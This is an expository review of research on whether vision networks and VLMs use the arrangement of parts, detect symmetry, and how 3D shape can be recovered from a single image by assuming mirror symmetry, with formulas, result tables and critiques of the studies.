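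The Frankensteins confused people but not the networks. Changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more like brains didn't produce configural processing, according to Nanowerk's *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022), which carries York University's account of the study. None of the networks accurately predicted which pictures people would get right or wrong.

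This is better evidence than the scrambled hammer, because the flip adds no teeth and leaves each half intact. Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip doesn't change a symmetric shape, such as an animal seen from the front, and that a solid black figure can hide small changes in arrangement. The result is also ambiguous, because a network that calls a Frankenstein bear a bear may be insensitive to the arrangement, or it may detect the wrong arrangement and still choose "bear" as the best available answer. A stricter test would use images in which the same parts, arranged differently, have different correct labels.

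### How a visual anagram works

A visual anagram arranges the same 16 square pieces into two different pictures, such as a wolf and an elephant. Doshi and colleagues made theirs using a diffusion-model method by Daniel Geng, Inbum Park and Andrew Owens. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, it uses a text description of the intended picture to estimate which part of the current image is noise.

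To make an anagram, the program runs two estimates at every step. Write *z* for the current noisy image and Π for the operation that moves its pieces into the second order. The program estimates the noise in *z* for the description "wolf", and the noise in Π(*z*) for the description "elephant". It then moves the pieces of the second estimate back to where they came from and adds the two:

*ε* = *ε*(*z*, wolf) + Π⁻¹[*ε*(Π(*z*), elephant)].

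The program repeatedly subtracts this combined noise to produce an image that looks like a wolf before its pieces are moved and like an elephant afterward. Each piece has to work in both pictures, so a dark curve might be part of the wolf's back in one and part of the elephant's leg in the other. All the descriptions specified simple black paint on a grey background.

The main set has 72 pairs, made from nine animals: bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A model earns a point only if it names both pictures of a pair correctly:

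configural shape score = (pairs with both pictures right) / (all pairs).

A model that uses the contents of the 16 pieces but ignores their order must give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, because they contain the same pieces. It could get one picture right in every pair, for an accuracy of 50%, but its configural shape score would be zero, because the score counts only pairs in which both answers are right. A model that guessed at random among the nine animals would get both right about 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9).

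### Which models pass

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained image models. None was a VLM that answers in text. The scores they give for individual models cover most of the range:

| Model | Trained on | Both pictures right |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs limited to windows of 9, 17 and 33 pixels | Category labels | 2.8%, 1.4%, 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Category labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Category labels | 23.6% |
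| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | Images alone | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (transformer) | Images with captions | 77.8% |

The best models scored almost as high as people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second before choosing one of nine icons. A good ImageNet score doesn't guarantee a good score on this test. The ViT and SigLIP models in the table are about the same size and about equally accurate on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams.

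Doshi and colleagues attribute the difference to training that makes a model connect parts with wholes. In DINOv2's training, one network receives a small crop of a photograph and learns to match the output of a second network that receives a larger crop. Training a model to match crops with captions similarly encourages it to connect parts with wholes, because a caption describes the whole scene. Models that learn by filling in missing pixels did less well, perhaps because they can often infer those pixels from nearby ones.

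This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in more than their type of training. They also learned from different collections of images, some of which may include more paintings than others. A network trained only on ImageNet photographs could do badly on black paint for the same reason that earlier networks did badly on line drawings. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models often classify one picture of a pair correctly, so the style can't be the whole problem. That's true, but a model that only sometimes recognizes objects in this style would also get one picture right more often than both.

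They also found that the model's design matters. A transformer cuts an image into small squares, called tokens, and has no built-in record of where each came from, so designers have to add one. The standard ViT learns a separate code for every position. Other versions use the offset between two tokens, such as "three to the left and one up". A ViT trained on category labels scored 38.9% with one of these relative codes and 51.4% with another, called rotary encoding. If the versions were otherwise trained alike, training on labels is enough to get a transformer most of the way to DINOv2-B/14's score.

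CNNs also seem able to use the arrangement of parts. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that networks were sensitive to the placement of facial features, in an experiment that changed either the features themselves, by swapping eyes or mouths, or their placement. All faces have the same parts in roughly the same order, so a network that has to tell people apart needs fine spatial detail, while one that only has to distinguish objects as different as a camel and a hammer often doesn't.

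### How the successful models combine distant parts

In a transformer, tokens exchange information only through attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mixture of the others. Doshi and colleagues could therefore block the exchange between tokens according to their distance. DINOv2-B/14 divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of tokens, each 14 pixels wide. The researchers let each token attend only to tokens one or two steps away in one condition, and only to tokens further away in the other. They applied this restriction to one layer at a time and exempted the summary token, which the classifier uses to produce its answer.

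Restricting a middle layer to nearby attention changed the summary token a lot and steeply lowered the anagram score, while restricting it to distant attention barely affected either. The same restrictions had much less effect in early and late layers. The ordinary ViT, which solves few anagrams, depended less on distant tokens. When the researchers blocked distant attention in several consecutive layers at once, the middle layers were again the ones the rest of the network couldn't compensate for.

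"Distant" here means outside a neighbourhood of two steps, which is at most five tokens (70 pixels) across, or slightly wider than a 64-pixel puzzle piece. The experiment shows that DINOv2 has to combine information over more than about one piece, as an anagram should require, but not that it combines all 16. The researchers measured the damage only on anagrams, not on ordinary photographs, so blocking the middle layers may hurt recognition in general.

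Comparing features gives a similar result, and this method also works for CNNs. Doshi and colleagues used three kinds of image pairs, 60 of each, with various animals. The pairs were, for example, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces, a wolf and an elephant made of different pieces, and two wolves made of different pieces. In ResNet-50, pairs that shared pieces had more similar features than the other pairs at every layer, including the last. In EVA-CLIP, this was true only in the early layers. By the last layer, sharing pieces made no difference, and the features of two wolves with no pieces in common were more similar than those of a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces.

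*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) separates the part of each token that encodes its position from the part that encodes its content. In high-scoring models, the position part keeps its structure deep into the network, while the content part changes to reflect what is elsewhere in the picture. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds both properties in DINOv2 and finds them weaker in a transformer trained on labels. This fits the result with relative position codes, since a model can't distinguish the wolf's arrangement from the elephant's without information about where each piece was.

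### Shape bias and the anagram score

Across the 86 models, the correlation between shape bias and the configural shape score is 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues used a corrected version of shape bias that also takes absolute accuracy into account:

corrected bias = √(*n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)) × √(*n*ₛ / *n*),

where *n* is the number of all images. The correction separates the two models in Kim and colleagues' example, which have the same shape bias although one of them rarely recognises either cue. That model gets 0.25 on this measure and the other gets 0.80. But the corrected score still rises when the experimenters merely remove the conflicting texture from the background.

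The two measures differ most clearly when training changes only one of them. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) had already found this in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, using an earlier index that compared a model's features for a photograph with its features for altered copies. The index was high if the features changed little when the picture was shifted, turned or resized but changed a lot when its pieces were shuffled. Training ResNet-50 on repainted images nearly quadrupled its shape bias but only raised the index from 0.242 to 0.250. Forcing networks to use only their most active units raised shape bias by 0.47 and lowered the index by 0.05. The index's low values are partly due to rotation, which a model could reasonably treat as a real change in the picture. The anagram tests don't have this problem, and their results for these training methods were the same.

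The anagram score also predicts other abilities better than shape bias does. It correlates at 0.81 with accuracy on noisy images, against 0.62 for shape bias, and at 0.76 with reliance on the object instead of the background, against 0.32. These correlations are across very different models, so they don't show that better use of arrangement improves the other abilities. Better training could improve all of them.

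### What a high score leaves open

A model can't solve an anagram using only what is inside the pieces, including their texture, colour and small bits of contour. The pictures do differ at the seams, where different pieces meet, so a model might learn something there. The networks limited to small windows are the control for this, because they can process every seam but can't relate distant parts. They solved two, one and four of the 72 pairs. Four is a little more than chance would usually give, so the seams may help slightly, but they can't explain a score of 78%.

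A model could rely on a part of the animal that is larger than a seam but smaller than the whole. A square of four neighbouring pieces can hold a head, for example, and a model that recognised heads would not need to check the legs. The two pictures are also not perfectly matched, because the researchers crop each 256-pixel picture to its central 224 pixels, which trims the outer pieces but not the inner ones. Neither point is likely to change the ranking of the models much. The ranking also held up on a larger set of 1,440 pairs, whose scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones, though the new pairs came from the same kind of generator and would share any quirks of its style.

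A model can also get every anagram right without any information about depth. The animals differ in their flat layout, so the model only needs to have learned that an elephant in a picture usually has a trunk-shaped region at one end and thick columns below. It doesn't need to know how far the trunk sticks out towards the camera, what the far side of the animal looks like, or whether a front view and a side view could belong to the same elephant. SigLIP's 78% is therefore evidence that it uses the 2D arrangement of parts, but not that it represents 3D shape.

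## Detecting symmetry in flat patterns

Visual anagrams make a model relate the parts of a picture to each other, but the parts still look like something, such as a trunk or a leg. Symmetry tests can remove even that. The simplest kind shows a grid of random grey squares, and the question is whether the right half is the mirror image of the left. For a grid *I* that is *W* columns wide, the answer is yes if

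*I*(*x*, *y*) = *I*(*W* + 1 − *x*, *y*) for every column *x* and row *y*.

### Why texture doesn't give the answer

A symmetric grid can be made by filling the left half at random and mirroring it on the right. Any small patch from one side of the midline is noise, as it is in a grid where both halves are random, so the patch's texture can't distinguish the two grids. They differ in how each square relates to the one in its mirrored position, which may be at the opposite edge of the picture.

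Mirror partners sit next to each other only at the midline. A symmetric grid therefore has pairs of identical neighbours all the way down the middle, and a small filter can detect them without comparing anything further out. A network can't pass by memorising random grids, since it never sees the same one twice, but it can learn features specific to the kind of grid it trained on, such as how far apart the innermost partners are. To catch this, testers train the network on some kinds of pattern and test it on others that look different but follow the same rule.

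### Training on narrow bands and testing on wide ones

In *Symmetry perception by deep networks*, Sundaram, Sinha and colleagues (2021) used 20-by-20 grids of squares. Most grids had a plain grey band down the middle. A 4-column band leaves eight random columns on each side, and an 18-column band leaves one. The training grids had either no band or a 4-column band, and half of them were symmetric. The held-out grids had a band of 2, 6, 14, 16 or 18 columns, or a darker 4-column band.

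Ten people learned the task from eight examples labelled only "class 1" or "class 2", with no mention of symmetry. They then classified 50 new grids almost perfectly. All of these grids had a 4-column band, so the experiment shows that people learn the rule quickly, but not how well they apply it to the widest bands.

The researchers then tested seven networks trained on ImageNet to recognise objects. Six were feed-forward CNNs, which process an image in a single pass, and one was recurrent, meaning that it processes the image repeatedly and carries information from one pass to the next. The networks did badly on every family when their weights were frozen and only a small classifier on top was trained, but fine-tuning helped a lot. Three of the CNNs reached ceiling on the training families and also did well on the 2-column, 6-column and dark bands. But with bands of 14 columns or more, the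 networks' accuracy fell by 20% to 50% (a 50% fall from a perfect score is chance).

The way the researchers made the asymmetric grids may explain this. The two halves were completely independent, so a network only needed to compare the innermost columns, because if those 20 pairs of squares match, the rest will too. In the training grids, the innermost partners were either adjacent or five columns apart. A network that compares squares up to about that distance gets a perfect training score and may manage a 6-column band, but with a 14-column band, all the pairs are too far apart for it to compare. The training grids without a band did contain matching pairs at every distance out to the edges, but a network didn't need to use them.

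Sundaram and colleagues next tried three designs better suited to long distances. A dilated CNN spaces out the points each filter samples, so the filter covers more of the image. CLIP's transformer can compare every patch with every other through attention. LSTM3 is a stack of three recurrent layers with learned gates that control what each layer retains. The dilated CNN and LSTM3 were trained from scratch on 100,000 grids with the same two kinds of band, while CLIP stayed frozen and only a linear probe on its features was trained.

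LSTM3 was almost perfect on every held-out family and on a new kind of grid with a single random column on each side, at varying distances from the midline. The dilated CNN got worse as these columns moved apart, and CLIP's accuracy varied with no clear pattern. The researchers also made symmetric photographs by replacing the right half of each picture with its mirrored left half. LSTM3 got 97% of these right, CLIP 89% and the dilated CNN 70%, though none had trained on photographs for this task.

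To see what the networks had learned, the researchers measured how differently each one represents every pair of images. They then correlated these differences with the ones that an ideal detector of a single property would produce:

| Network | Symmetry at any band width | Symmetry with narrow bands only | Presence of a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| DenseNet | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
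| Dilated CNN | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| CLIP | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| LSTM3 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the object-recognition networks rely on the presence of the band. That fits the results for ResNet101, but DenseNet most resembles a detector that works on narrow bands and fails on wide ones, as if it had learned a real comparison that only covers short distances.

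### How repeated local steps can compare distant squares

At each step, a recurrent layer updates its state *h* at every position *p* with the same rule:

*h*ₜ(*p*) = *f*(*I*, *h*ₜ₋₁), using only the values in a small neighbourhood of *p*.

The rule uses only nearby squares, but information can travel a little further at every step. Take a single row of six squares with the grey levels 3, 7, 2, 2, 7, 5. The first step compares the two values at the midline, 2 and 2, which match. Each half then shifts its values one place towards the middle, so the next step compares the two 7s, which also match. The following step compares 3 with 5 and records a mismatch at the midline. The same rule works for a 14-column band, but the outer values take more steps to reach the midline. A feed-forward CNN has separate filters in each layer, so it may have to learn the comparison separately for each distance.

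LSTM3's actual procedure is probably messier than this idealised version, but its accuracy does depend on time as the idea predicts. When the random columns were within two squares of the midline, it needed fewer than 30 steps to get more than 99% right. When they were eight squares away, it needed 50, whereas the idealised procedure would take about eight. The network's internal activity also looked the same for symmetric and asymmetric grids early on, but by the last step the midline stood out only for the symmetric ones.

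The study's title refers to the "inadequacy of feed-forward architectures", which is too strong. The object-recognition networks learned from at most 4,000 grids, while LSTM3 learned from 100,000. Only the dilated CNN had the same training as LSTM3. CLIP's own weights were kept fixed, so the experiment shows that its existing features don't make symmetry easy to read out, but leaves open whether a transformer could learn to detect it. Recurrence alone isn't enough, because the recurrent network trained on ImageNet did no better than the CNNs. LSTM3's advantage may come from depth and weight sharing, since a recurrent network that runs for 50 steps amounts to a very deep feed-forward network whose layers all share their weights.

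LSTM3 also lost its advantage when the training images changed. The researchers retrained all three designs on crops of about 500 photographs, half of which showed symmetric things. Accuracy on the test crops was 91% for LSTM3, 88% for the dilated CNN and 92% for CLIP, but none of them could then handle the random grids reliably. Even the 91% may be too high, because the researchers made 24 altered copies of each photograph and seem to have divided the copies into training and test sets afterwards. If so, most test images had near-duplicates in the training set.

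### An image-trained network on random dots

A network might also pick up symmetry without any training on it, since people often photograph symmetric things from the front. Bonneh and Tyler (2025), in *The canonical deep neural network as a model for human symmetry processing*, tested this on VGG-16, a CNN trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They used patterns of 56 by 56 random dots with one, two or four axes of symmetry.

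A pattern with four axes contains eight copies of the same triangle, so a network could tell it from noise by the repetition alone. As a control, Bonneh and Tyler cut each symmetric pattern into blocks of 4 by 4 dots and shuffled them, which keeps much of the local repetition but destroys the overall symmetry. For each layer they measured the distance *D* between its response to a symmetric pattern and its response to a fully random one, and did the same for the scrambled patterns. The score is the gap between the two averages in units of their spread *σ*:

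*d*′ = (mean log *D* for symmetric − mean log *D* for scrambled) / *σ*.

The first two of the network's eight main stages hardly separated symmetric patterns from scrambled ones. The separation appeared at the third stage and was largest at the sixth, the first in which every unit receives input from the whole image. Brain scans of people show a similar order, with little response to symmetry in the early visual areas and a clear response in later ones. Even at the sixth stage, the separation (*d*′) was only about 1, which Bonneh and Tyler equate with roughly 75% correct, whereas people are almost perfect on such patterns after a tenth of a second.

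To find out how far apart the matching dots could be, Bonneh and Tyler widened the gap between the two halves. With a gap of four dots, the third stage's *d*′ fell to zero. The sixth stage's *d*′ also fell at first, because most of its signal came from dots close to the midline, but then stayed at about 0.6 even with a gap of 32 dots. So an ordinary feed-forward CNN carries a weak signal about long-range symmetry, which is further evidence that these networks aren't inadequate in general. The signal also grew with the share of dots that had a matching partner, so it doesn't come from just a few pairs.

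The network also resembles people in some details. Its sixth stage responded more strongly to symmetry about a vertical axis than about a horizontal one. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* reports a related effect in VGG-16, which represents left-right mirror images as more alike than up-down ones. The effect grows from layer to layer and is missing from an untrained copy of the network, so it must come from training on photographs. Swapping dark and light on one side of the pattern made almost no difference to VGG-16, and it makes little difference to people. Such a pattern isn't strictly symmetric, since it breaks the equation at nearly every dot, so the network must respond to something looser than exact mirror equality.

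Bonneh and Tyler avoid claiming that VGG-16 detects symmetry. Their *d*′, like a probe's score, doesn't show that any later layer uses the difference. It could also understate what the layer contains, because it weights every unit equally, while a trained probe could pick out the useful ones.

### Newer vision transformers and VLMs

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether models, like people, tend to treat symmetric regions of a picture as objects rather than background. The researchers trained linear probes on the features of 25 vision transformers to label patches of photographs as object or background. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to images made of four wavy-edged columns, two of them symmetric. The probes showed no clear preference for the symmetric columns, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The features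 may still contain information about symmetry that the probes didn't use to identify objects.

*SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tests VLMs on four symmetry tasks built from icons and simple shapes, with 100 questions each. In one, the model picks a picture's mirror axis from six options: vertical, horizontal, either diagonal, both vertical and horizontal, or none. In another, it chooses the missing tile of a symmetric two-by-two grid. In the other two, it identifies which of four decorative strips, or four wallpaper patterns, follows a different symmetry rule from the rest.

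| | Name the axis | Complete the grid | Odd strip | Odd wallpaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 17% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Humans | 69% | 76% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 61% | 26% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59% | 41% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 54% | 34% | 40% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 11% | 21% | 32% |

GPT-5 names the axis almost as well as people do, but the human score is a weak basis for comparison because it comes from only about 30 answers by people with no training in the task, some of whom may have confused the two diagonals. On the strips, GPT-5 does no better than chance. Gemini 3 Flash scores 11% on the grids, well below chance, which suggests a problem with the form of its answers as well as with its vision. Labs have since released several stronger generations of models, but in one example from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026),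 ten Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models of different sizes all called a symmetric silhouette asymmetric when they had to answer without reasoning first.

Alam and colleagues also held out one family of puzzles, the wallpapers. They trained four small Qwen models on 20 other kinds of puzzle, including the axis, grid and strip tasks. All four models then improved on the wallpapers, by 4 to 12 points. With 100 questions, any one of these gains could be luck, but the fact that all four improved suggests that a little of the training carried over.

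A model can answer multiple-choice questions like these without checking the whole picture, since one mismatched icon can rule out an axis. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) describes a stricter test. Researchers gave Google's Veo video models a 10-by-16 grid with a pattern on the left half and asked them to fill in the right half symmetrically. An attempt counted as correct only if every cell was right.

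### Symmetric pictures and symmetric objects

A very short program could get a perfect score on the random grids by flipping each picture left to right, subtracting the result from the original and checking whether anything remains. The program needs no information about depth, surfaces or objects, because the symmetry in these tests is a property of the picture. A network that passes with held-out families has learned a general relation between distant pixels, which is more than texture, but it may be doing no more than the program does.

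The same program fails on most photographs of symmetric objects, because light from one side or an uneven background is enough to leave a difference after the subtraction. The three networks that Sundaram and colleagues trained on random grids also all did poorly on ordinary photographs of such objects. Viewpoint is a bigger obstacle. A face is nearly symmetric as a solid object, but when it turns away from the camera, one cheek covers more of the picture than the other and an ear may disappear. The correct answer then depends on whether the question is about the picture, which is no longer symmetric, or the face, which still is.

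## Recovering a 3D shape from one image by assuming symmetry

A program can work out the depth of each feature of a turned face from one photograph by assuming that the face itself is symmetric. This is possible because the asymmetry in the picture depends on the angle of the turn and on the depth of each feature. *Current status of mathematical foundations of the Gestalt concepts in psychophysics* explains that a symmetric object is redundant because it contains the same half twice. One photograph therefore shows that half from two directions, much as two cameras would.

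Zygmunt Pizlo, a vision scientist at the University of California, Irvine, has worked with Li, Sawada and others to build a theory of human vision on the idea that a 3D shape can be recovered from one image by assuming the shape is symmetric. The geometry is sound, but researchers disagree about whether people use it.

### Depth from a pair of mirror points

A solid has mirror symmetry if a plane divides it so that every point on one side has a partner on the other. The line joining two partners, here called a mirror line, meets the plane at a right angle, and the plane cuts the line in half. The derivation needs only these two facts.

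In an orthographic image, only the depth *z* of each point is unknown. We can rotate the image until the mirror lines run along *x*, so that partners have the same height *y*. We can also put the origin on the symmetry plane, because sliding the object along the line of sight changes neither its shape nor its image. If *s* is the angle between the line of sight and the plane's normal (the direction at right angles to the plane), the normal points along (sin *s*, 0, cos *s*).

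Suppose two partners land at *x*₁ and *x*₂. Their mirror line runs along the normal, which fixes the difference between their depths:

*z*₁ − *z*₂ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) cot *s*.

The midpoint of the line lies on the plane, so its direction from the origin is at right angles to the normal. This gives (*x*₁ + *x*₂) sin *s* + (*z*₁ + *z*₂) cos *s* = 0, which fixes the sum of the depths:

*z*₁ + *z*₂ = −(*x*₁ + *x*₂) tan *s*.

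Adding the two equations and halving gives one depth, and subtracting them and halving gives the other:

*z*₁ = −½(*x*₁ + *x*₂) tan *s* + ½(*x*₁ − *x*₂) cot *s*

*z*₂ = −½(*x*₁ + *x*₂) tan *s* − ½(*x*₁ − *x*₂) cot *s*.

For example, let *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1. At 45 degrees, tan *s* and cot *s* are both 1, so the depths are −2 + 1 = −1 and −2 − 1 = −3. At 60 degrees the same two image points get different depths:

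| | *s* = 45° | *s* = 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the first point | −1 | −2.89 |
| Depth of its partner | −3 | −4.04 |
| Distance between the partners | 2.83 | 2.31 |
| Distance from the origin to their midpoint | 2.83 | 4.00 |

Both columns describe symmetric objects that produce the same image. The object at 60 degrees is narrower across the symmetry plane and longer within it than the one at 45 degrees, and its ratio of length to width is 1.73 times as large, which is tan 60° divided by tan 45°. The ratio is proportional to tan *s*.

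Every pair of symmetric points on the object shares the same *s*, so extra pairs add no new unknowns. They don't help to find *s* either, because the formulas give an answer for any value of *s*. Symmetry therefore reduces the problem from one unknown depth per point to one unknown number for the whole object. Pizlo's group describes that number as the object's aspect ratio.

The method fails from two viewing directions. When a face is seen from straight ahead, *s* is 90 degrees and partners land at equal distances on either side of the midline, so the image is perfectly symmetric and symmetry gives no information about how far the nose sticks out. In exact profile, *s* is 0 and partners land on top of each other, so the width of the face is unknown. The symmetric patterns in "Detecting symmetry in flat patterns" are like the view from straight ahead, where a solid's symmetry is least useful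 for recovering its depth.

### Choosing one shape from the family

To get a single shape, a program needs some other way to choose *s*. Pizlo and his colleagues mainly use compactness, which compares an object's volume *V* with its surface area *A*:

compactness = 36π*V*² / *A*³.

The factor 36π makes the score 1 for a sphere, the most compact shape. A cube scores 0.52, and a box four times as long as it is wide and high scores 0.31. The program tries every *s* and keeps the most compact result, which amounts to assuming that objects aren't very elongated. For objects with thin parts, such as a bird's wings, Beers and Pizlo compute the score for the convex hull, the shape that a tight wrapping would enclose.

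Li and colleagues had found that *V*/*A*³ matched people's choices better than *V*²/*A*³. Beers and Pizlo compared such formulas in a simulation with 600 objects. They recovered each object from one image, turned the result by 7.5 degrees, and recovered it again from the new image. *V*²/*A*³ gave the most consistent shapes across the two views, while *V*/*A*³ came close to choosing the shape with the smallest range of depth. *V*/*A*³ may therefore match people's choices partly because of a preference for shallow shapes. Neither formula follows from the geometry of projection, and both will recover the wrong shape when the real object is unusually long.

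A second plane of symmetry gives better information because it fixes the aspect ratio without any assumption about how elongated cars usually are. A car as a whole has one symmetry plane, and each wheel has its own. Each plane produces a family of shapes with its own unknown angle. In a clean image, the car's family and the wheel's family assign the same depths to the wheel at only one pair of angles, so the program searches for the pair at which the depths agree best.

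A perspective image can also fix *s* in principle. Mirror lines are parallel in space, so in perspective they converge on a vanishing point, as railway tracks do. A line from the camera's centre to that point is parallel to the mirror lines and therefore to the plane's normal. If the vanishing point is at distance *v* from the centre of the image, and the image plane is at distance *f* from the camera's centre, then

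tan *s* = *v* / *f*.

The hard part is locating the vanishing point. When an object is small or far away, its mirror lines are almost parallel in the image, so a tiny error in their direction moves the vanishing point a long way. People seem to have the same trouble. Beers (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for recovering 3D natural shapes from perspective images*, varied the simulated distance of everyday objects and found that people often judged shape less accurately as the distance grew.

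### Line drawings and the parallel-line shortcut

Many experiments on this theory use line drawings of polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. A line drawing shows the edges and leaves the faces blank, with no shading, paint or texture. A strategy based on texture therefore cannot use cues such as a weave that looks finer where a surface turns away. Unfamiliar polyhedra also keep people from relying on what they remember about the proportions of chairs or cars.

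The lines joining mirror-image points are parallel in space, so they are still parallel in an orthographic image. A model can therefore test whether a solid is symmetric by matching likely pairs of points, joining each pair with a line and checking whether the lines are parallel. This requires neither a value for *s* nor any computation of depth.

Checking only for parallel mirror lines works extremely well, because the formulas above turn any set of point pairs with parallel mirror lines into a symmetric object. If the image contains only isolated points, it contains no other evidence of symmetry, so recovering the 3D shape would give the same answer. The answers can differ when the object's faces are supposed to be flat, because the symmetric object that the formulas produce may have bent faces. Unlike a model that only checks for parallels, one that recovers the shape could detect this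 and reject the object.

Whether a test controls for the shortcut therefore depends on how the testers made the asymmetric solids:

| How the asymmetric solid is made | Mirror lines in an orthographic image | What the parallel check reports |
|---|---|---|
| Every corner moves in a random direction | Not parallel | Asymmetric, which is right |
| The solid stretches along the line of sight | Parallel | Symmetric, which is wrong |
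| The solid shears, like a pushed stack of cards | Parallel | Symmetric, which is wrong |

Only the last two rows could reveal that a model uses the shortcut, but they aren't fair items for a single-image test. Stretching a solid along the line of sight doesn't change its orthographic image. Jayadevan, Sawada and colleagues (2018) prove in *Perception of 3D Symmetrical and Nearly Symmetrical Shapes* that the image of each sheared solid also fits a whole family of symmetric solids. A person needs a second eye or a second view to answer such items correctly. A fair control for single images would use asymmetric solids whose mirror lines stay parallel but whose symmetric interpretations all have bent faces.

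The same question applies to Sawada's 2010 work on symmetry detection, which Jayadevan and colleagues cite as evidence that people see imperfectly symmetric objects as imperfect. A condition controls for the shortcut only if the mirror lines stay parallel and the flatness of the faces is the only cue to the asymmetry. In later experiments, people reliably detected mirror symmetry in solids but were close to chance with rotational symmetry. Their success with mirror symmetry depended partly on whether the contours were flat and partly on the geometric regularities that mirror symmetry leaves in an image, such as parallel mirror lines. This suggests that people use both kinds of information, so they may solve some of these items without recovering the whole solid.

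### Recognising a solid from a new direction

Parallel lines in one picture don't show what the object looks like from another side. A model therefore can't use them as a shortcut in tests of shape constancy, which is the ability to see an object as having the same shape from different directions.

In an early series of experiments, people watched solids turn on a computer screen and had to recognise them from new viewpoints. They succeeded reliably when the screen showed a polyhedron's edges, but failed when it showed only the corners, or the corners joined in random order.

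Li and Pizlo then compared six kinds of object in an experiment described in *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception*. The objects were an ordinary symmetric polyhedron, its corners alone, its corners joined at random, a symmetric polyhedron with bent side faces, a flat-faced asymmetric polyhedron made from half of a symmetric one, and an asymmetric polyhedron with bent faces. People saw two pictures in succession and said whether they showed the same shape. When the shape was the same, the two viewpoints were 90 degrees apart. Jayadevan and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that shape constancy is at chance for completely asymmetric objects and reliable for objects that are symmetric or have symmetric parts.

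That contrast doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, because a random tangle of lines also lacks faces and an enclosed volume. The early experiments then tested some of these properties separately. Recognition was reliable when the contours were flat and when their shapes and connections left few possible interpretations. Symmetry also helped, but it was one of several factors. Flat faces can strongly constrain a solid's shape even without symmetry.

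Symmetry may also help people judge shape by showing them which way an object is facing, rather than by helping them calculate depth. *Bilateral Symmetry Has No Effect on Stereoscopic Shape Judgments* (Yu, Petrov and Todd, 2021) reviews experiments in which people judged symmetric objects more accurately than asymmetric ones across changes of viewpoint. In one, the advantage disappeared when the experimenters drew a visible contour across the middle of each object. In another, it shrank when people knew how far the object had turned. Both results suggest that symmetry helps mostly by showing an object's orientation, as the contour does.

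*Bilaterally Symmetric 3D Reconstructor (BiS3D)* (Hii, 2025) describes a program that recovers the full 3D shape of a polyhedron from a single orthographic image, and gives it the same kind of test. The program first looks for pairs of similar contours that could be mirror images of each other in 3D, and uses symmetry to work out their depths. It then extends the depths to the remaining visible edges by assuming that faces are flat. It fills in the hidden back by reflecting one half of the object in the symmetry plane. The aspect ratio is still unknown at this point, so the program chooses the one that makes the shape most compact.

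BiS3D finds the mirror partners itself, so it is more complete than models that receive them as input. To decide whether two images show the same polyhedron, it recovers a solid from each and measures their overlap as the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. Hii varied how much the angle of the symmetry plane differed between the two images, which affected both people and the program. The theory predicts such an effect because the most compact shape for one view of an object may not be the most compact for another. The program can't be storing only the parallel directions in each image, because that would not give it two solids to compare. Its method applies only to flat-faced symmetric solids, and a similar pattern of errors doesn't prove that people take the same steps.

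### Adjusting a solid until it matches a picture

Constancy experiments test whether people see the same shape twice, but not which shape they see. To find that out, Pizlo's group shows observers a still object next to a rotating one and has them adjust the rotating one until the two seem to have the same shape.

Jayadevan and colleagues used this method with 90 polyhedra in a virtual-reality headset. Thirty were symmetric and 60 were sheared versions of symmetric solids. The three observers, two of whom were co-authors, had three controls that could produce both symmetric and asymmetric solids with the same orthographic image. Each polyhedron appeared once at a simulated distance of one metre and once at a kilometre, enlarged a thousand times to look the same size. At a kilometre the two eyes receive practically the same picture, so this condition approximates viewing with one eye.

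Before adjusting, the observers said whether the solid looked symmetric. They called 80% to 95% of the symmetric solids symmetric at one metre, and 65% to 80% at a kilometre. These figures mean little without the answers for the sheared solids, since someone who always said "symmetric" would score 100%. One observer was right about the sheared solids roughly twice as often as the other two, so those two were right about half of them at most.

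The sheared solids keep their mirror lines parallel in space, so the parallel-line shortcut should fail on them. The shortcut would produce the two observers' errors, but so would a strong expectation of symmetry. At a kilometre, the picture couldn't have shown whether a solid was symmetric. At one metre, the slight differences between the two eyes' images could have, and the observer who did best also took twice as long over the adjustments.

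The adjusted shapes were fairly accurate for the symmetric solids. In most of those that observers had called symmetric, matching angles on the two sides differed by no more than 9 degrees on average. Depths showed no systematic stretching or squashing. The sheared solids gave noisier results. To predict the adjusted shapes at a kilometre, Jayadevan and colleagues used a model that finds the solid with the lowest cost:

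cost = *w* × asymmetry − compactness / (greatest compactness available).

Here compactness means *V*/*A*³, and the weight *w* sets how strongly the model prefers symmetry. For nearby objects, the model also uses the depth order of the visible corners, which two eyes can supply. Two observers later compared their own adjusted shape with the model's, side by side, and chose the one closer to what they saw in the still solid. Their choices were fairly evenly split, though one observer preferred the model's shape in almost 70% of trials at a kilometre. The model therefore predicts what these observers saw well, but the researchers had fitted its weights to the same observers' settings.

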